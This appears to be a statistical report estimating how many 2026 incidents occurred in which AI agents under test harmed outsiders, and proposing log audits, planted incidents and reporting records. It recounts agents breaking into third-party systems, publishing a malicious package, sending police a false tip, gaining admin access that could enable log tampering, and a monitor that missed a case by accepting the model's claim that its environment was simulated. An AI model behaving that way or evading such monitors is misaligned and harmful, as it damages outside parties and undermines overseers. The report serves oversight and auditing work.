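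Whitehead and colleagues measured the effect of using the data to choose a model. They simulated 10,000 sets of lists resembling the UK slavery data, with a known number of unseen victims, then repeated the simulation with dependences added among three lists.

| Simulated data | Method | 95% intervals that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence between pairs only | All pairs included | 94.4% |
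| Dependence between pairs only | Pairs chosen one at a time, as in 2014 | 39.1% |
| Dependence among three lists too | All pairs included | 2.0% |
| Dependence among three lists too | Pairs chosen one at a time, as in 2014 | 0% |

The first two rows are strong evidence against the 2014 interval, because only the choice of pairs differs between them. The last two rows come from an extreme case with just 648 unseen victims. The UK data barely support that figure, since its interval runs from 7 to 61,629. These two rows show how badly an interval can fail when its assumption is wrong, but not how often that happens.

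Binette and Steorts tested the method on real people with a technique that Hook and Regal developed for disease data. The UK's local authorities listed 94 potential victims, 40 of whom were also on other lists. Binette and Steorts hid the local authorities' list, used the overlaps between the other lists among those 40 people to estimate how many people were on the hidden list, and compared the estimate with the true figure of 94. They did this for 11 lists from the UK, the Netherlands and Australia, using four methods. The median estimate was between 14 and 39 per cent too low, depending on the method. The 95 per cent intervals contained the true number between 60 and 90 per cent of the time. A model that treated all the lists as independent did about as well as the others.

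These results are encouraging for such small overlaps, as Binette and Steorts say. But the test included only people who were on at least one list, so it left out those who are hardest to find. With so few lists, the differences between the methods could also be due to chance.

They also calculated how inaccurate estimates become when some people are easier to find than others. In one example, each of two lists has an average chance of 11 per cent of recording a person, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points between people. Together the two lists find a fifth of the population, and the estimate is 44 per cent too low. By the same formula, adding a third list of this kind reduces the error to about 17 per cent.

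Finally, Binette and Steorts added the UK victims to the data in random order and recalculated the estimate as they went. One recent method had given a narrow interval for the full data, but with a few more or a few fewer victims, the interval widened to about 4 to 12 times the number of known victims, or roughly 11,000 to 33,000. They concluded that the narrow interval was a fluke.

### Checklist for an outside reader

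Readers can spot most of these problems without refitting the models. An estimate with several of the signs below could still be close to the truth, but readers couldn't rely on its stated interval to judge how close.

| Failure sign | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates swing between models | Whether the researchers report totals from every model that fits, and not only the one they chose | Two estimates of Dutch trafficking victims in 2014 were 17,812 and 7,840, and their intervals did not overlap |
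| One cell drives the result | How much the total changes if each small count rises or falls by a few cases | The 349 people in the English drug data |
| Referrals feed the lists | How and when each source learned of each case | Doctors' patient lists and prescription records |
| Overlaps are tiny | How many cases are on two or more lists, and how many combinations of lists are empty | In New Orleans, 12 of 185 known trafficking victims were on more than one list, and one model gave an interval with no upper limit |
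| There is no outside check | Whether a survey, register or new list that played no part in the estimate supports it | Drug deaths and surveys cast doubt on the figure of 927,000 drug users, but UK slavery has no equivalent |

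## A trial estimate from the incidents disclosed in 2026

The public record for January to August 2026 contains 19 incidents that fit the working definition and are described well enough to list separately. Applying the two-list formula to them gives an estimated total of about 25. That figure is almost certainly too low, for reasons visible in the same 19 incidents.

### The incidents and who found them

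A source gets credit for an incident only if it learned of the incident without being told by another source in the table. Irregular counts as a tester alongside the labs, so its notice to OpenAI is not a second discovery. AISI's notice, which reached OpenAI on 3 August, is not one either. A victim gets credit for noticing an intrusion even if it couldn't tell that an agent was responsible.

"Yes?" marks a doubtful credit that is counted in the main coding but not in a sceptical one. "No?" marks a doubtful credit that is counted only in a generous coding. A dash means there is no public evidence that the source discovered the incident, though it may have done so.

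| Incident | Tester's own review | Affected party's own detection | Journalists or researchers | Bounty or security report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into third parties' systems | Yes | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a company with the target's name | Yes | – | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | Yes | No? | – | – |
| Anthropic research model breaks into an application | Yes | – | – | – |
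| OpenAI model exploits a real website | Yes | – | – | – |
| Meta model breaks into a company | Yes | – | Yes? | – |
| Gemini guesses passwords at one company | Yes | – | Yes? | – |
| Gemini uses exposed credentials at a second | Yes | – | Yes? | – |
| Gemini uses exposed credentials at a third | Yes | – | Yes? | – |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| OpenAI agents use Hugging Face users' credentials, May | Yes | – | – | – |
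| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare statistics portal | Yes | – | – | – |
| Agent in AISI's test offers malicious code to a project | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| OpenAI agents fill DseWiki with messages | Yes? | Yes | Yes | – |
| OpenAI agents flood RubyGems | No? | Yes | Yes? | – |
| OpenAI agents edit and probe Wikimedia's sites | – | Yes? | – | – |
| Claude sends the police a false tip | Yes | – | – | – |
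| Claude submits visa applications | Yes | – | – | – |
| Agents probe a US Department of Education site | – | – | Yes | – |

The first nine incidents happened in test environments that Irregular built. The bounty column is empty, so the calculations use the other three lists.

The table omits some known activity. OpenAI's "few accounts" and the posts that volunteers found on dozens of other websites can't be split into incidents. The table also omits most of the milder cases in Anthropic's October report, because that report mixes evaluations with internal use. Adding them would lengthen only the testers' list.

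The count excludes two later disclosures. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in October, after the period ends, in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated staff. The events involved Trajectory Labs and a third-party alignment evaluation, and the agents reached no private data. On 14 October, volunteers writing for the nonprofit Transluce reported that MiniMax, GLM and Grok models had tried to bypass registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency. According to Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, the attempts occurred during public benchmark runs, and the volunteers did not establish that any succeeded.

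### The hard calls

OpenAI already knew about the Hugging Face intrusion from the victim's announcement when its own alert went off. But nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face, and OpenAI's technical report presents the detection as its own, so both sides are credited with detecting the intrusion. The AISI case is a clearer overlap. Unusual network traffic alerted the institute, while a person on GitHub warned publicly that the proposed code contained malware, as a diagram reproduced by Willison shows. That person could not have known that a government test was responsible.

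In the PyPI case, the registry's security systems removed the package automatically. But the most seriously affected party was the security company whose credentials the model took, and nothing suggests that the company noticed. The registry's removal of the package counts as detection by the victim only under the generous coding.

The press credits for Google and Meta are weaker, because both stories may have come from insiders who knew what the testers had found. According to The Star, Meta confirmed its case on the day The Information reported it from unnamed sources. The main coding includes these four credits because neither company had made its case public, but the sceptical coding excludes them.

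RubyGems' staff saw the attack in May but didn't know who was behind it. The researchers who named OpenAI's agents in September were investigating an attack that had already been publicly reported, so they are credited only with identifying the attacker. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company had already found the attack in its logs. Wikimedia searched its sites only after news about other platforms. The sceptical version of the estimate rejects Wikimedia's discovery and therefore omits the incident, which is on no other list.

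*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Department of Education case, based on traces the researchers found in a Portuguese web archive. On 17 June, agents sent the site more than 200,000 requests, including one crude, unsuccessful hacking attempt. Over 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and nearly all of those fitted one question in a public benchmark of web research. The most likely explanation is therefore a test of an OpenAI model. When the researchers told the department in September, it had seen no effect on its services.

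The same group found four more cases that only the generous version includes. One is a series of failed attempts on Library and Archives Canada, which the researchers don't confidently attribute to OpenAI. The other three are attempted hacks of public data providers in May and June. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes these three and links at least some of the wider activity to OpenAI's agents.

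One of those providers was the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which agents targeted on 20 and 21 June. An OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare statistics portal on 19 June. No public evidence connects the two events, but if they came from the same run, they are one incident that both OpenAI and outside researchers found.

### The estimates

In the main coding, testers found 16 incidents and victims noticed 5, with 3 on both lists. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 17 × 6 ÷ 4 − 1 = 24.5 incidents. The table also shows the results for the other codings and from Chao's formula, which uses all three lists.

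| Version | Testers | Victims | Both | Chapman's total | 95% range | Chao's minimum total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main coding | 16 | 5 | 3 | 25 | 18–109 | 25 |
| Sceptical coding | 15 | 4 | 2 | 26 | 17–222 | 43 |
| Generous coding | 17 | 6 | 5 | 20 | 18–47 | 32 |
| Main coding without Hugging Face | 15 | 4 | 2 | 26 | 17–222 | 25 |
| Main coding, strict threshold of harm | 13 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 14–138 | 16 |

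The ranges are based on the share of the victims' incidents that testers also found. Testers found 3 of the 5, and an exact binomial calculation gives a range of 15 to 95 per cent for the true share. Dividing the 16 incidents on the testers' list by these shares gives 17 to 109, but the two lists already contain 18 different incidents, so the range is 18 to 109. Like the intervals in earlier examples, these ranges allow only for chance and assume that the lists are independent.

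Chapman's total stays between 20 and 26 for the broad definition, but this narrow range offers little reassurance. The generous coding gives the lowest total, 20, because most of the doubtful credits it includes turn an incident found by one side into one found by both. That total is also impossible, since that version of the table contains 23 incidents, including five that only outside researchers found.

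Removing Hugging Face barely changes the main estimate but doubles the upper end of the range. In the sceptical coding, removing it leaves AISI's case as the only overlap, and the estimated total becomes 29, with a range of 16 to about 1,670.

Chao's formula depends heavily on the four press credits for Google and Meta. Rejecting only those credits raises its result from 25 to 44, because four incidents then appear on one list instead of two. Neither figure is a proven minimum, because the testers' list is more than three times as long as the victims' list.

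The estimate depends more on the incidents OpenAI has kept private than on any of these choices. In the main coding, each extra incident that only a tester found raises Chapman's total by 1.5. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, and most of those cases are not in the table. If 20 of the missing cases met the definition and no victim had noticed them, the total would rise from about 25 to about 55.

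### The same calculation in August

An analyst who tried this on 7 August, two days after Meta's disclosure, would have had seven incidents on the testers' list: three from Anthropic, two from OpenAI, and one each from AISI and Meta. Victims had noticed two of them, at Hugging Face and in the AISI case. Chapman's formula would have given 8 × 3 ÷ 3 − 1 = 7, implying that no incidents were missing from the list. Chao's would have given about 9.

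The main table now has 12 more incidents, all of which had begun before that date. RubyGems' staff had reported theirs in May, but nobody outside OpenAI could have put it on a list of agent tests. The formula failed because it used the two overlapping incidents to estimate how well victims could notice all the others, and both of those incidents were conspicuous.

### How often victims noticed

Of the 16 incidents that testers found, only seven have public accounts that show whether the victim noticed. Hugging Face, the people around the open-source project and DseWiki's administrator noticed. Services Australia, the Philadelphia police and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July did not. The detection rate is therefore 3 in 7, or 43 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 82 per cent.

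The known cases of break-ins to an organisation's private systems are Hugging Face, Services Australia and Anthropic's two. Of these four victims, only Hugging Face noticed, and the interval for the true rate runs from about 1 to 81 per cent. Without Hugging Face, none of the remaining three noticed, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 71 per cent. These figures exclude RubyGems and Wikimedia because testers are not known to have found those incidents themselves, and including victims who are known mainly because they noticed would inflate the rate.

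The three detections also have little to do with how well a typical company monitors its systems. Hugging Face has unusually good monitoring. The agent in AISI's test needed a maintainer to approve its code, so it was bound to attract a person's attention. The messages on DseWiki were public pages on a site that had hardly changed in ten years. A quiet break-in at a small company would probably go unnoticed far more often.

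The other nine incidents are counted as unnoticed in the main coding because nothing disclosed shows whether the victims noticed. Google, for example, made sure that the three companies knew, but any of them may have already noticed. If all nine victims had noticed, Chapman's total would fall from 25 to 19.

### Irregular and the summer's reviews

Nine of the 16 incidents on the testers' list came from Irregular's environments. Irregular's account is mostly about the scenario whose fictional company shared its name with a real domain. Models from several customers attacked that domain, and Irregular describes the labs' later disclosures as "not materially separate incidents".

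The table lists them separately because each lab was testing its own model. But the incidents involving Opus 4.7, OpenAI's model and perhaps Meta's may all have had the same victim. If that victim had noticed, several overlaps would have appeared at once. Nine incidents with so much in common provide much less information than nine unrelated ones, and the ranges above don't account for this. Counting Irregular's nine as a single incident would reduce Chapman's total to between 12 and 13.

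Estimating Irregular's incidents separately doesn't help. Testers found nine and no victim is known to have noticed any, so the formula gives 10 × 1 ÷ 1 − 1 = 9. When the victims' list is empty, the formula always returns the testers' own count, as if they had found everything. On 7 August the same calculation would have given five. Irregular declined that day to tell a reporter whether other clients were affected, according to Martin (2026) in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Google's three incidents and Anthropic's fourth became public over the next six weeks.

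The timing of the discoveries creates another problem. Testers made only three of their 16 finds without a search prompted by the Hugging Face news: OpenAI's alert, AISI's alert and, apparently, OpenAI's visit to DseWiki in June. These three are also the only ones that victims are known to have noticed. The other 13 seem to have come from searches of old logs after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July.

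We would expect this if testers and victims both soon notice conspicuous incidents, while quiet ones stay hidden until someone reads the logs. The two-list formula then underestimates the total. If the testers' list had included only the three incidents they found unprompted, the formula would have given a total of 5, the same number that victims noticed. The wave of reviews revealed 13 more, and any quiet incidents at a tester that held no such review would still be on neither list.

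### Which tests the result describes

The incidents in the table come from tests by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and AISI. Eleven of the 19 happened in tests of hacking ability, nine of them in environments built by one contractor. Most of the rest involved agents looking things up or filling in forms on the open web. The estimate at best describes hacking tests at a few large Western developers and their partners, plus some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with web agents.

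The estimate can't be extended to Chinese developers, xAI or small companies. Their absence from the table is weak evidence that they had no incidents. Sabin noted in September that Google had been one of the only labs without a disclosed lapse, although Google had known about its three incidents since July. A published search that finds nothing is more informative. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

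Open-weight models raise a further difficulty because anyone can download and test them. The licence for GLM-5.2, one of the models in the Environmental Protection Agency case, permits this. If a public licence counts as the developer's permission, the definition covers every hobbyist who runs a benchmark, and no list of testers could be complete. Those runs might come from the model's developer, a rival or a student.

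### Whether to publish a number

A responsible analyst could publish the table and report 19 known incidents under the broad definition, 14 of which meet the strict threshold. Even these counts depend on judgements about who was behind a few of the attacks, but readers can check each judgement.

The estimated total of 25 doesn't meet the standard that Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues set, because nobody could defend the assumption that testers and victims find incidents independently. Printing the range of 18 to 109 beside it would not warn readers enough, because that range depends on the same assumption. Readers who saw 19 known incidents and an estimated total of 25 would also reasonably conclude that more than three-quarters had come to light. The August calculation would have implied that all of them had.

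## Estimates from test logs, random audits and planted incidents

An agent test run normally leaves a log, so a tester can number its runs, pick some at random and read them. For testers that kept their logs and are willing to give access to them, this is a far more direct way to estimate how many tests harmed outsiders than comparing announcements with victims' reports. Researchers who estimate the number of trafficking victims or drug users have to compare partial lists, because nobody has a full list to sample from.

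Logs can also show which events came from the same test run when public traces cannot. Information Age reported that OpenAI's agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare just before it entered the Medicare portal. Only OpenAI's logs can show whether the attempts on the institute over the next two days came from the same run.

So far the labs have used their logs to look for incidents, and have published little about how many their searches miss.

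### What the labs' searches found

Anthropic's July search of 141,006 runs missed the set of transcripts that included the January break-in. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to do the search because the volume was large and it wanted to disclose quickly. Anthropic says that before July it monitored some high-risk evaluations, but generally ran automated reviews afterward on only a sample of transcripts.

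The September search covered every transcript from the Frontier Red Team, Anthropic's group for testing dangerous abilities, along with many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments, and the logs of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its task. The search first scanned these 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that showed such signs and found the four known incidents again, but no others "of similar or worse severity".

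That wording doesn't rule out milder cases, and there were some. Anthropic discovered the false police tip of 18 July on 28 September, almost three weeks after it published the results of the wider search. Either the search didn't include that run, or the tip fell below the severity level Anthropic was reporting.

OpenAI's search is larger still and had covered billions of runs by 12 August, according to Information Age's timeline of the Medicare breach. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that the company is working back through its records month by month, using a broad search, then three rounds of AI review to narrow down the results, and finally human investigators to examine what remains. OpenAI estimates that one person would need about 66 million years to read all the text being searched.

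OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still ranks the Hugging Face break-in as the most severe case, but the search was turning up new cases in the autumn. On 25 September, Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

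The main result of OpenAI's search is the number of organisations it has notified, which is a poor substitute for the number of incidents. OpenAI notifies an organisation if a model bypassed the organisation's security controls or affected the availability of its services, and also does so in doubtful cases. It notified four Australian government bodies, but TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the only confirmed unauthorised access was to the Medicare portal.

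Repeated filtering can also lose real incidents. If each of the three AI rounds kept 90 per cent of the incidents that reached it, only 73 per cent would reach a human investigator. Researchers also cannot compare the three rounds as if they were three separate lists, because each round receives only what the previous one let through.

### Anthropic's searches as two lists

The July search found three incidents, and the September search found those three and one more. The pond formula gives 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, and so does Chapman's. This doesn't show that the list of four is complete, because the pond formula always returns the length of the longer list when that list contains everything on the shorter one. It would have given the same answer if both searches had missed another 50 incidents.

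Even if the two searches were independent, three incidents would be too few for a reliable estimate. The September search found all three of the July incidents, which, by an exact calculation, is consistent with it finding anywhere from 29 to 100 per cent of all incidents. At 29 per cent, the total would be about 14.

The searches were also not independent. Anthropic knew about all four incidents before it widened the search, so it would have noticed if the new method had failed to pick them up. Both searches used AI to read transcripts, and both could miss an incident that looks harmless in the transcript. The July list could not have included the January incident, because that incident's transcript was not in the set that Anthropic searched. The September result is good evidence that the 481 million transcripts contain few other break-ins as conspicuous as the four, but it is much weaker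 evidence about less conspicuous ones.

### Random audits

A random audit tests a search by reading a random sample of the items the search excluded. Lawyers use one, called an elusion test, after software sorts documents for a lawsuit. They read a random sample of the documents the software rejected.

The first stage of Anthropic's September search set aside 471.8 million transcripts. Suppose auditors drew 10,000 of these at random and found no harm to outsiders in any. Under the statistical rule of three, if none of n random draws has a certain feature, the 95 per cent upper bound on its share is about 3 ÷ n. The bound here is about 3 in 10,000, so the 471.8 million transcripts could still include about 141,500 harmful ones.

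Anthropic would learn almost nothing about rare events from the audit. If the pile contained 100 harmful transcripts, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of including even one. To lower the bound to 100 harmful transcripts, Anthropic would need to sample about 14 million and find none that were harmful. At ten minutes per transcript, that is more than 1,100 years of full-time work for one person. Claude has already reviewed 9.2 million transcripts and could do the audit faster, but it might repeat its mistakes from the search.

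Auditors can do much better by dividing the transcripts into groups and concentrating on those where harm was possible, since an agent can hardly harm an outsider it cannot reach. The last row of the table is a hypothetical example in which network records show outside traffic in one million of the transcripts that the first stage set aside.

| Group | Transcripts | Upper bound if 10,000 are clean | Clean sample needed for a bound of 100 |
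|---|---|---|---|
| Set aside by the first stage | 471.8 million | 141,500 | 14 million |
| Sent to Claude for review | 9.2 million | 2,800 | 270,000 |
| Set aside, but with outside traffic | 1 million | 300 | 30,000 |

Reading 30,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person about two and a half years. A team of ten could do it in about three months, which would be feasible for a company of Anthropic's size.

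The saving depends on knowing which runs were online, and labs have been wrong about this. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the misconfigured environments were sealed, and Claude's instructions contained the same error. Auditors should therefore group runs by the traffic that network equipment recorded, not by the settings or the prompt. Spot checks can't replace those records, because even if auditors checked 10,000 supposedly offline runs and found them all offline, more than 100,000 others in a group this large could still have been online.

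An audit counts affected runs, whereas the estimates so far have counted incidents. The Opus 4.7 incident involved four runs, so a random draw is four times as likely to hit it as a single-run incident. Auditors can correct for this by counting each run they draw from that incident as a quarter of an incident. An upper bound on affected runs is also an upper bound on incidents, because every incident includes at least one run.

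According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, almost no other developer could run a search on that scale, but small testers have an easier task because they have fewer runs to check. An evaluator with 5,000 runs could read 300 at random and, if all were clean, put the upper bound at about 50 of the 5,000. Reading all 5,000 would take one person about five months. AISI read all 122 runs of its exercise.

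### Planted incidents

If a search of the logs finds no incidents, there may be none, or the search may have missed them. Planted incidents help distinguish these two possibilities. Someone outside the review team adds artificial incidents to the logs, and the team reviews the logs as usual. The share of planted incidents it finds is an estimate of its recall, the share of real incidents it would find. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of ordinary bags. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed planting errors in software to estimate how many real ones the testers had missed, much as biologists release marked fish into a pond to estimate how many fish it holds.

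Suppose a review finds 45 of 50 planted incidents and 18 real ones. Its estimated recall is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 78 to 97 per cent. Dividing 18 by the recall gives an estimated total of 20 real incidents, or between 19 and 23 over that interval.

This works only if the planted incidents are as hard to find as the real ones. Suppose 40 of the 50 planted incidents are conspicuous and the review finds them all, but it finds only 5 of the 10 quiet ones. Overall recall is still 90 per cent. But if 12 of the 18 real incidents it found are conspicuous and 6 are quiet, the estimate should be 12 plus 6 ÷ 0.5, or 24. This estimate is also much less certain than the overall recall suggested, because finding 5 out of 10 is compatible with a true recall for quiet incidents of anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent. A tester therefore needs to plant many quiet incidents to estimate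 how many real ones occurred.

Anthropic did something similar when it ran its monitors on the incidents it already knew about. New monitors, which watch a run live and can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the PyPI case and caught the others. If "the others" means the remaining two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, recall was 67 per cent, with an interval of about 9 to 99 per cent. That estimate is too imprecise to be useful, but the miss shows how such a monitor can fail. Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated that claim as true.

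Known incidents make poor test cases because some search has already found them. A better set would vary the target, the length of the run, the kind of effect and what the agent writes about its own actions. Testers could also let agents attack the testers' own dummy systems, though the logs might reveal that the systems aren't real targets. When Anthropic rebuilt the PyPI scenario as a simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. Whoever plants the cases must also keep a list of them, or the tester may mistake one for a real incident.

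### A second list that is independent by design

Random selection can provide the independence that the lists from 2026 lacked, and national statistics offices have long used it to check their censuses. After a census, the US Census Bureau draws a random sample of areas and sends interviewers to list the homes and residents there without using the census records. It then matches the two lists and applies a version of the pond formula. Using this method, called a post-enumeration survey, the bureau estimated that the 2020 census had missed 18.8 million people, although duplicates and other additions offset nearly all of these omissions in the national total.

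The survey isn't fully independent of the census, because people who avoid census takers tend to avoid survey interviewers too. The bureau partly corrects for this among adult Black men by comparing the numbers of men and women in the survey with those implied by birth and death records. An audit of logs doesn't depend on people agreeing to be interviewed, so it can come closer to independence than the survey does.

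Robert Lyles, a biostatistician at Emory University, and his colleagues developed a method for disease surveillance that fits this situation well. They start with a full list of the people who might have a disease, such as the patients in a cancer registry. One source of cases is whatever doctors and laboratories report. The other, which they call the anchor stream, is a random sample of the whole list, and they check everyone in it whether or not anyone has reported them. Since the researchers chose the size of the sample, they know every person's chance of being in it and don't have to estimate that chance from the overlap:

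total = cases found by the ordinary source + (cases found only by the random sample ÷ share sampled)

Suppose a tester has one million runs and its search has confirmed that 30 of them affected outsiders. Auditors draw 10 per cent of all the runs at random and find 8 affected ones, 3 already known and 5 new. The anchor-stream estimate of the total is 30 + 5 ÷ 0.1 = 80 affected runs. The pond formula gives the same total, 30 × 8 ÷ 3 = 80. If the sample had included only 2 of the known runs and the same 5 new ones, the pond formula would have given 30 × 7 ÷ 2 = 105, while the anchor-stream estimate would still have been 80.

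The random sample covers everything the original search missed, so the estimate isn't biased, however strongly that search favoured severe cases. It is still subject to chance, and with only 5 new finds, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 45 to 145.

The method assumes that auditors recognise every affected run they read. Lin Ge, Lyles and colleagues have extended it to diagnostic tests with known error rates, and planted incidents could be used to measure the error rate of auditors. If the auditors in the example recognised only 80 per cent of affected runs, the estimated number that the search missed would rise from 50 to about 63.

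Audits could also improve estimates for testers that keep no logs. Suppose audits at several labs found 20 incidents, 3 of which the victims had noticed. If other testers' victims were equally alert and had noticed 30 incidents, the estimated total would be 200. The interval would be very wide, from about 80 to more than 900, and researchers would still have to work out which victims' reports involved agent tests. But the estimated chance that a victim notices would come from audited incidents, whereas the three-in-seven figure from the public record rests mostly on conspicuous cases.

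### Estimating what more testing would reveal

Ecologists have formulas for estimating how many species in a forest remain undiscovered. *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (Marcel Böhme, 2018) applies them to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each input is a sample, and each distinct behaviour of the program, such as a particular crash, is a species. One of the formulas, which I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour by dividing the number of behaviours seen exactly once by the number of inputs tried.

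For agent tests, the species could be kinds of unauthorised action. Suppose auditors read 100,000 random runs and see five kinds once and three kinds twice. The chance that the next run shows a new kind is about 5 in 100,000. Chao's lower bound, in its large-sample form, estimates that at least about four more kinds remain unseen (5² ÷ (2 × 3)). These figures don't estimate the number of incidents, but auditors could use them to decide when to stop reading and to recognise that their planted cases don't yet cover every kind of harm.

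One could also treat each incident as a species and each affected run as a sighting. Anthropic's seven affected runs came from four incidents, three seen once and one seen four times. Good's formula gives a 3 in 7 (43 per cent) chance that another affected run would belong to a new incident. A version of Chao's formula that works when no incident has been seen exactly twice estimates three unseen incidents, for a total of seven. Comparing Anthropic's two searches gave an estimated total of four.

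Seven isn't a better estimate than four, because it assumes the affected runs are a random sample from a larger number, whereas Anthropic was trying to find them all. Böhme's formulas mainly concern what further testing would find, and if the searches missed nothing, the three extra incidents haven't happened yet. The formulas also require independent samples, and runs aren't independent when agents leave one another instructions, as OpenAI's did on DseWiki.

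### What logs can't settle

Some logs no longer exist, and others belong to a contractor. Even a complete log ends when the run does, so it misses any later harm. Mythos 5's session, for example, timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package. If the model had published it just before the timeout, the harm would have come after the transcript ended.

An agent might also delete or change logs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's own cloud infrastructure. Such access could in principle make this possible, so auditors need copies of the logs that agents can't reach. Recent runs should be easier to audit than old ones. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI said in November that it now monitors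 all internal uses of its models that involve tools, though this can't recover anything it failed to record in the spring.

A complete log can still mislead its readers, as happened in the PyPI case. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified only about 1 per cent of the results of its actions as signs of the real internet. When Anthropic showed the same results one at a time to fresh copies of the model, without the surrounding reasoning, the copies labelled 79 per cent as probably real. Reviewers may therefore judge better if they see what the agent did before reading its account, though Anthropic didn't test this on its monitors.

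Human reviewers also make mistakes. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, its staff sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms. At least two people should read each audited run separately, without knowing whether the search had flagged it. Their disagreements would give a rough idea of how often one reader is wrong, but not of how often both are.

These methods all require the lab to give auditors access and let them choose what they read. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI set the terms of the outside review of the Hugging Face break-in, limiting it to about a week of activity and excluding a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which might allow METR to draw its own random sample.

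Even then, METR would need a complete list of runs to draw from. The July search missed some transcripts, though nobody at Anthropic had hidden them. Even an auditor who read all 141,006 runs on Anthropic's list that month would not have found the January break-in. Random sampling protects against a biased selection from the list, but it can't catch runs that aren't on it. Without legal powers to demand the full records, an outsider has to rely on the lab's assurance that the list is complete.

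## The records and rules a credible estimate would need

Researchers need a complete list of runs to audit them at random, and to compare sources, they need entries they can match. Testers already hold most of this information. But as of December 2026, no law clearly requires them to report every agent test that harms an outsider, and none of the rules described below requires them to report how much testing they do.

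### A minimum record

A useful record could be short enough for a tester to complete in an hour. The table shows a completed record for the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police.

| Field | Example | Why an estimate needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identifier | A number that Anthropic would issue with its notice | Prevents double counting |
| Date of the event | 18 July | Keeps every list to the same period |
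| Date of discovery | 28 September | Shows which lists could have included the incident when they closed |
| Dates of reports | Police, 7 or 8 October; public, 9 October | Shows who could have told whom |
| Kind of test | Made-up tasks on randomly selected webpages | Connects the incident to an amount of testing |
| Model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Helps with matching |
| Internet access | Intended | Separates deliberate access from misconfiguration |
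| Affected party | A code standing for the police department | Allows matching without a name |
| Effect | A false statement on a public form | Allows both strict and broad counts |
| How each source learned | Anthropic from its logs, the police from Anthropic, the press from their announcements | Shows which discoveries were independent |

The last field matters most because researchers can't separate real overlaps from passed-on news without it. A tester can collect part of it when notifying a victim, by asking whether anyone there recorded anything unusual before the notice arrived. Alerts and support tickets are dated, so the answer doesn't have to depend on memory. For nine of the 16 incidents on the testers' list, nobody has published whether the victim had an earlier record.

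Warning a victim promptly also ends their chance to discover the incident unaided. Nobody should delay a warning to improve an estimate, but researchers can adjust for this effect if they know how long each victim had before being warned.

Since 1999, the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) system has given publicly known software flaws numbers that any company or database can quote. A similar number for each agent incident would help once the tester and the victim were in contact. It couldn't link two independent discoveries of the same incident, because neither finder would know that the other had a number. An estimate depends on these overlaps, so somebody would also have to compare the affected parties.

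A third party can make that comparison without names. The tester and the victim each run the victim's web domain through the same mathematical function, which turns it into a code, and the third party checks whether the codes match. With the function alone, a computer could convert every registered domain and look up the match, so contributors would add a secret key before converting the domain. They would share the key with each other but send their codes only to the third party, which wouldn't have the key.

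### The amount of testing

Each tester would also file regular totals of its runs and hours, including tests in which nothing went wrong. The totals should be broken down by kind of test, and should separate runs with no internet access from runs with intended or accidental access. They should also list training separately, because a developer's training runs can greatly outnumber its evaluations.

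Testers should also state how many logs they kept and reviewed. Suppose Lab A reviews all of its 200,000 runs and finds four that affected outsiders. Lab B also has 200,000 runs, but reviews a random 20,000 and finds one. Lab A's rate is 2 per 100,000 reviewed runs, and Lab B's is 5. One affected run is too few to show that Lab B's tests affect outsiders more often, but readers who saw only the raw counts would confidently conclude that Lab A's do.

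An auditor could check the list of runs against computing bills. Every run uses processors, and the team that pays for them usually keeps its records separately from the team that runs the tests. If the bills show many more hours than the list accounts for, some runs are missing. This check would probably expose a large omission, though it wouldn't prove that the list is complete.

Labs may object that publishing the totals would reveal their training spending to competitors. Publishing ranges after a six-month delay would reduce that risk, and the auditor could keep the exact figures.

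### Who could link the lists

Health researchers have a well-tested way to link confidential records. In Western Australia's system, which dates from 1995, the staff who match records see names and dates of birth but no medical details. Researchers then receive the medical details with the names removed. For agent tests, a linking body would use the codes and dates to decide which reports describe the same incident. It would then remove the codes and give researchers the effects, the kinds of test and which lists each incident appeared on.

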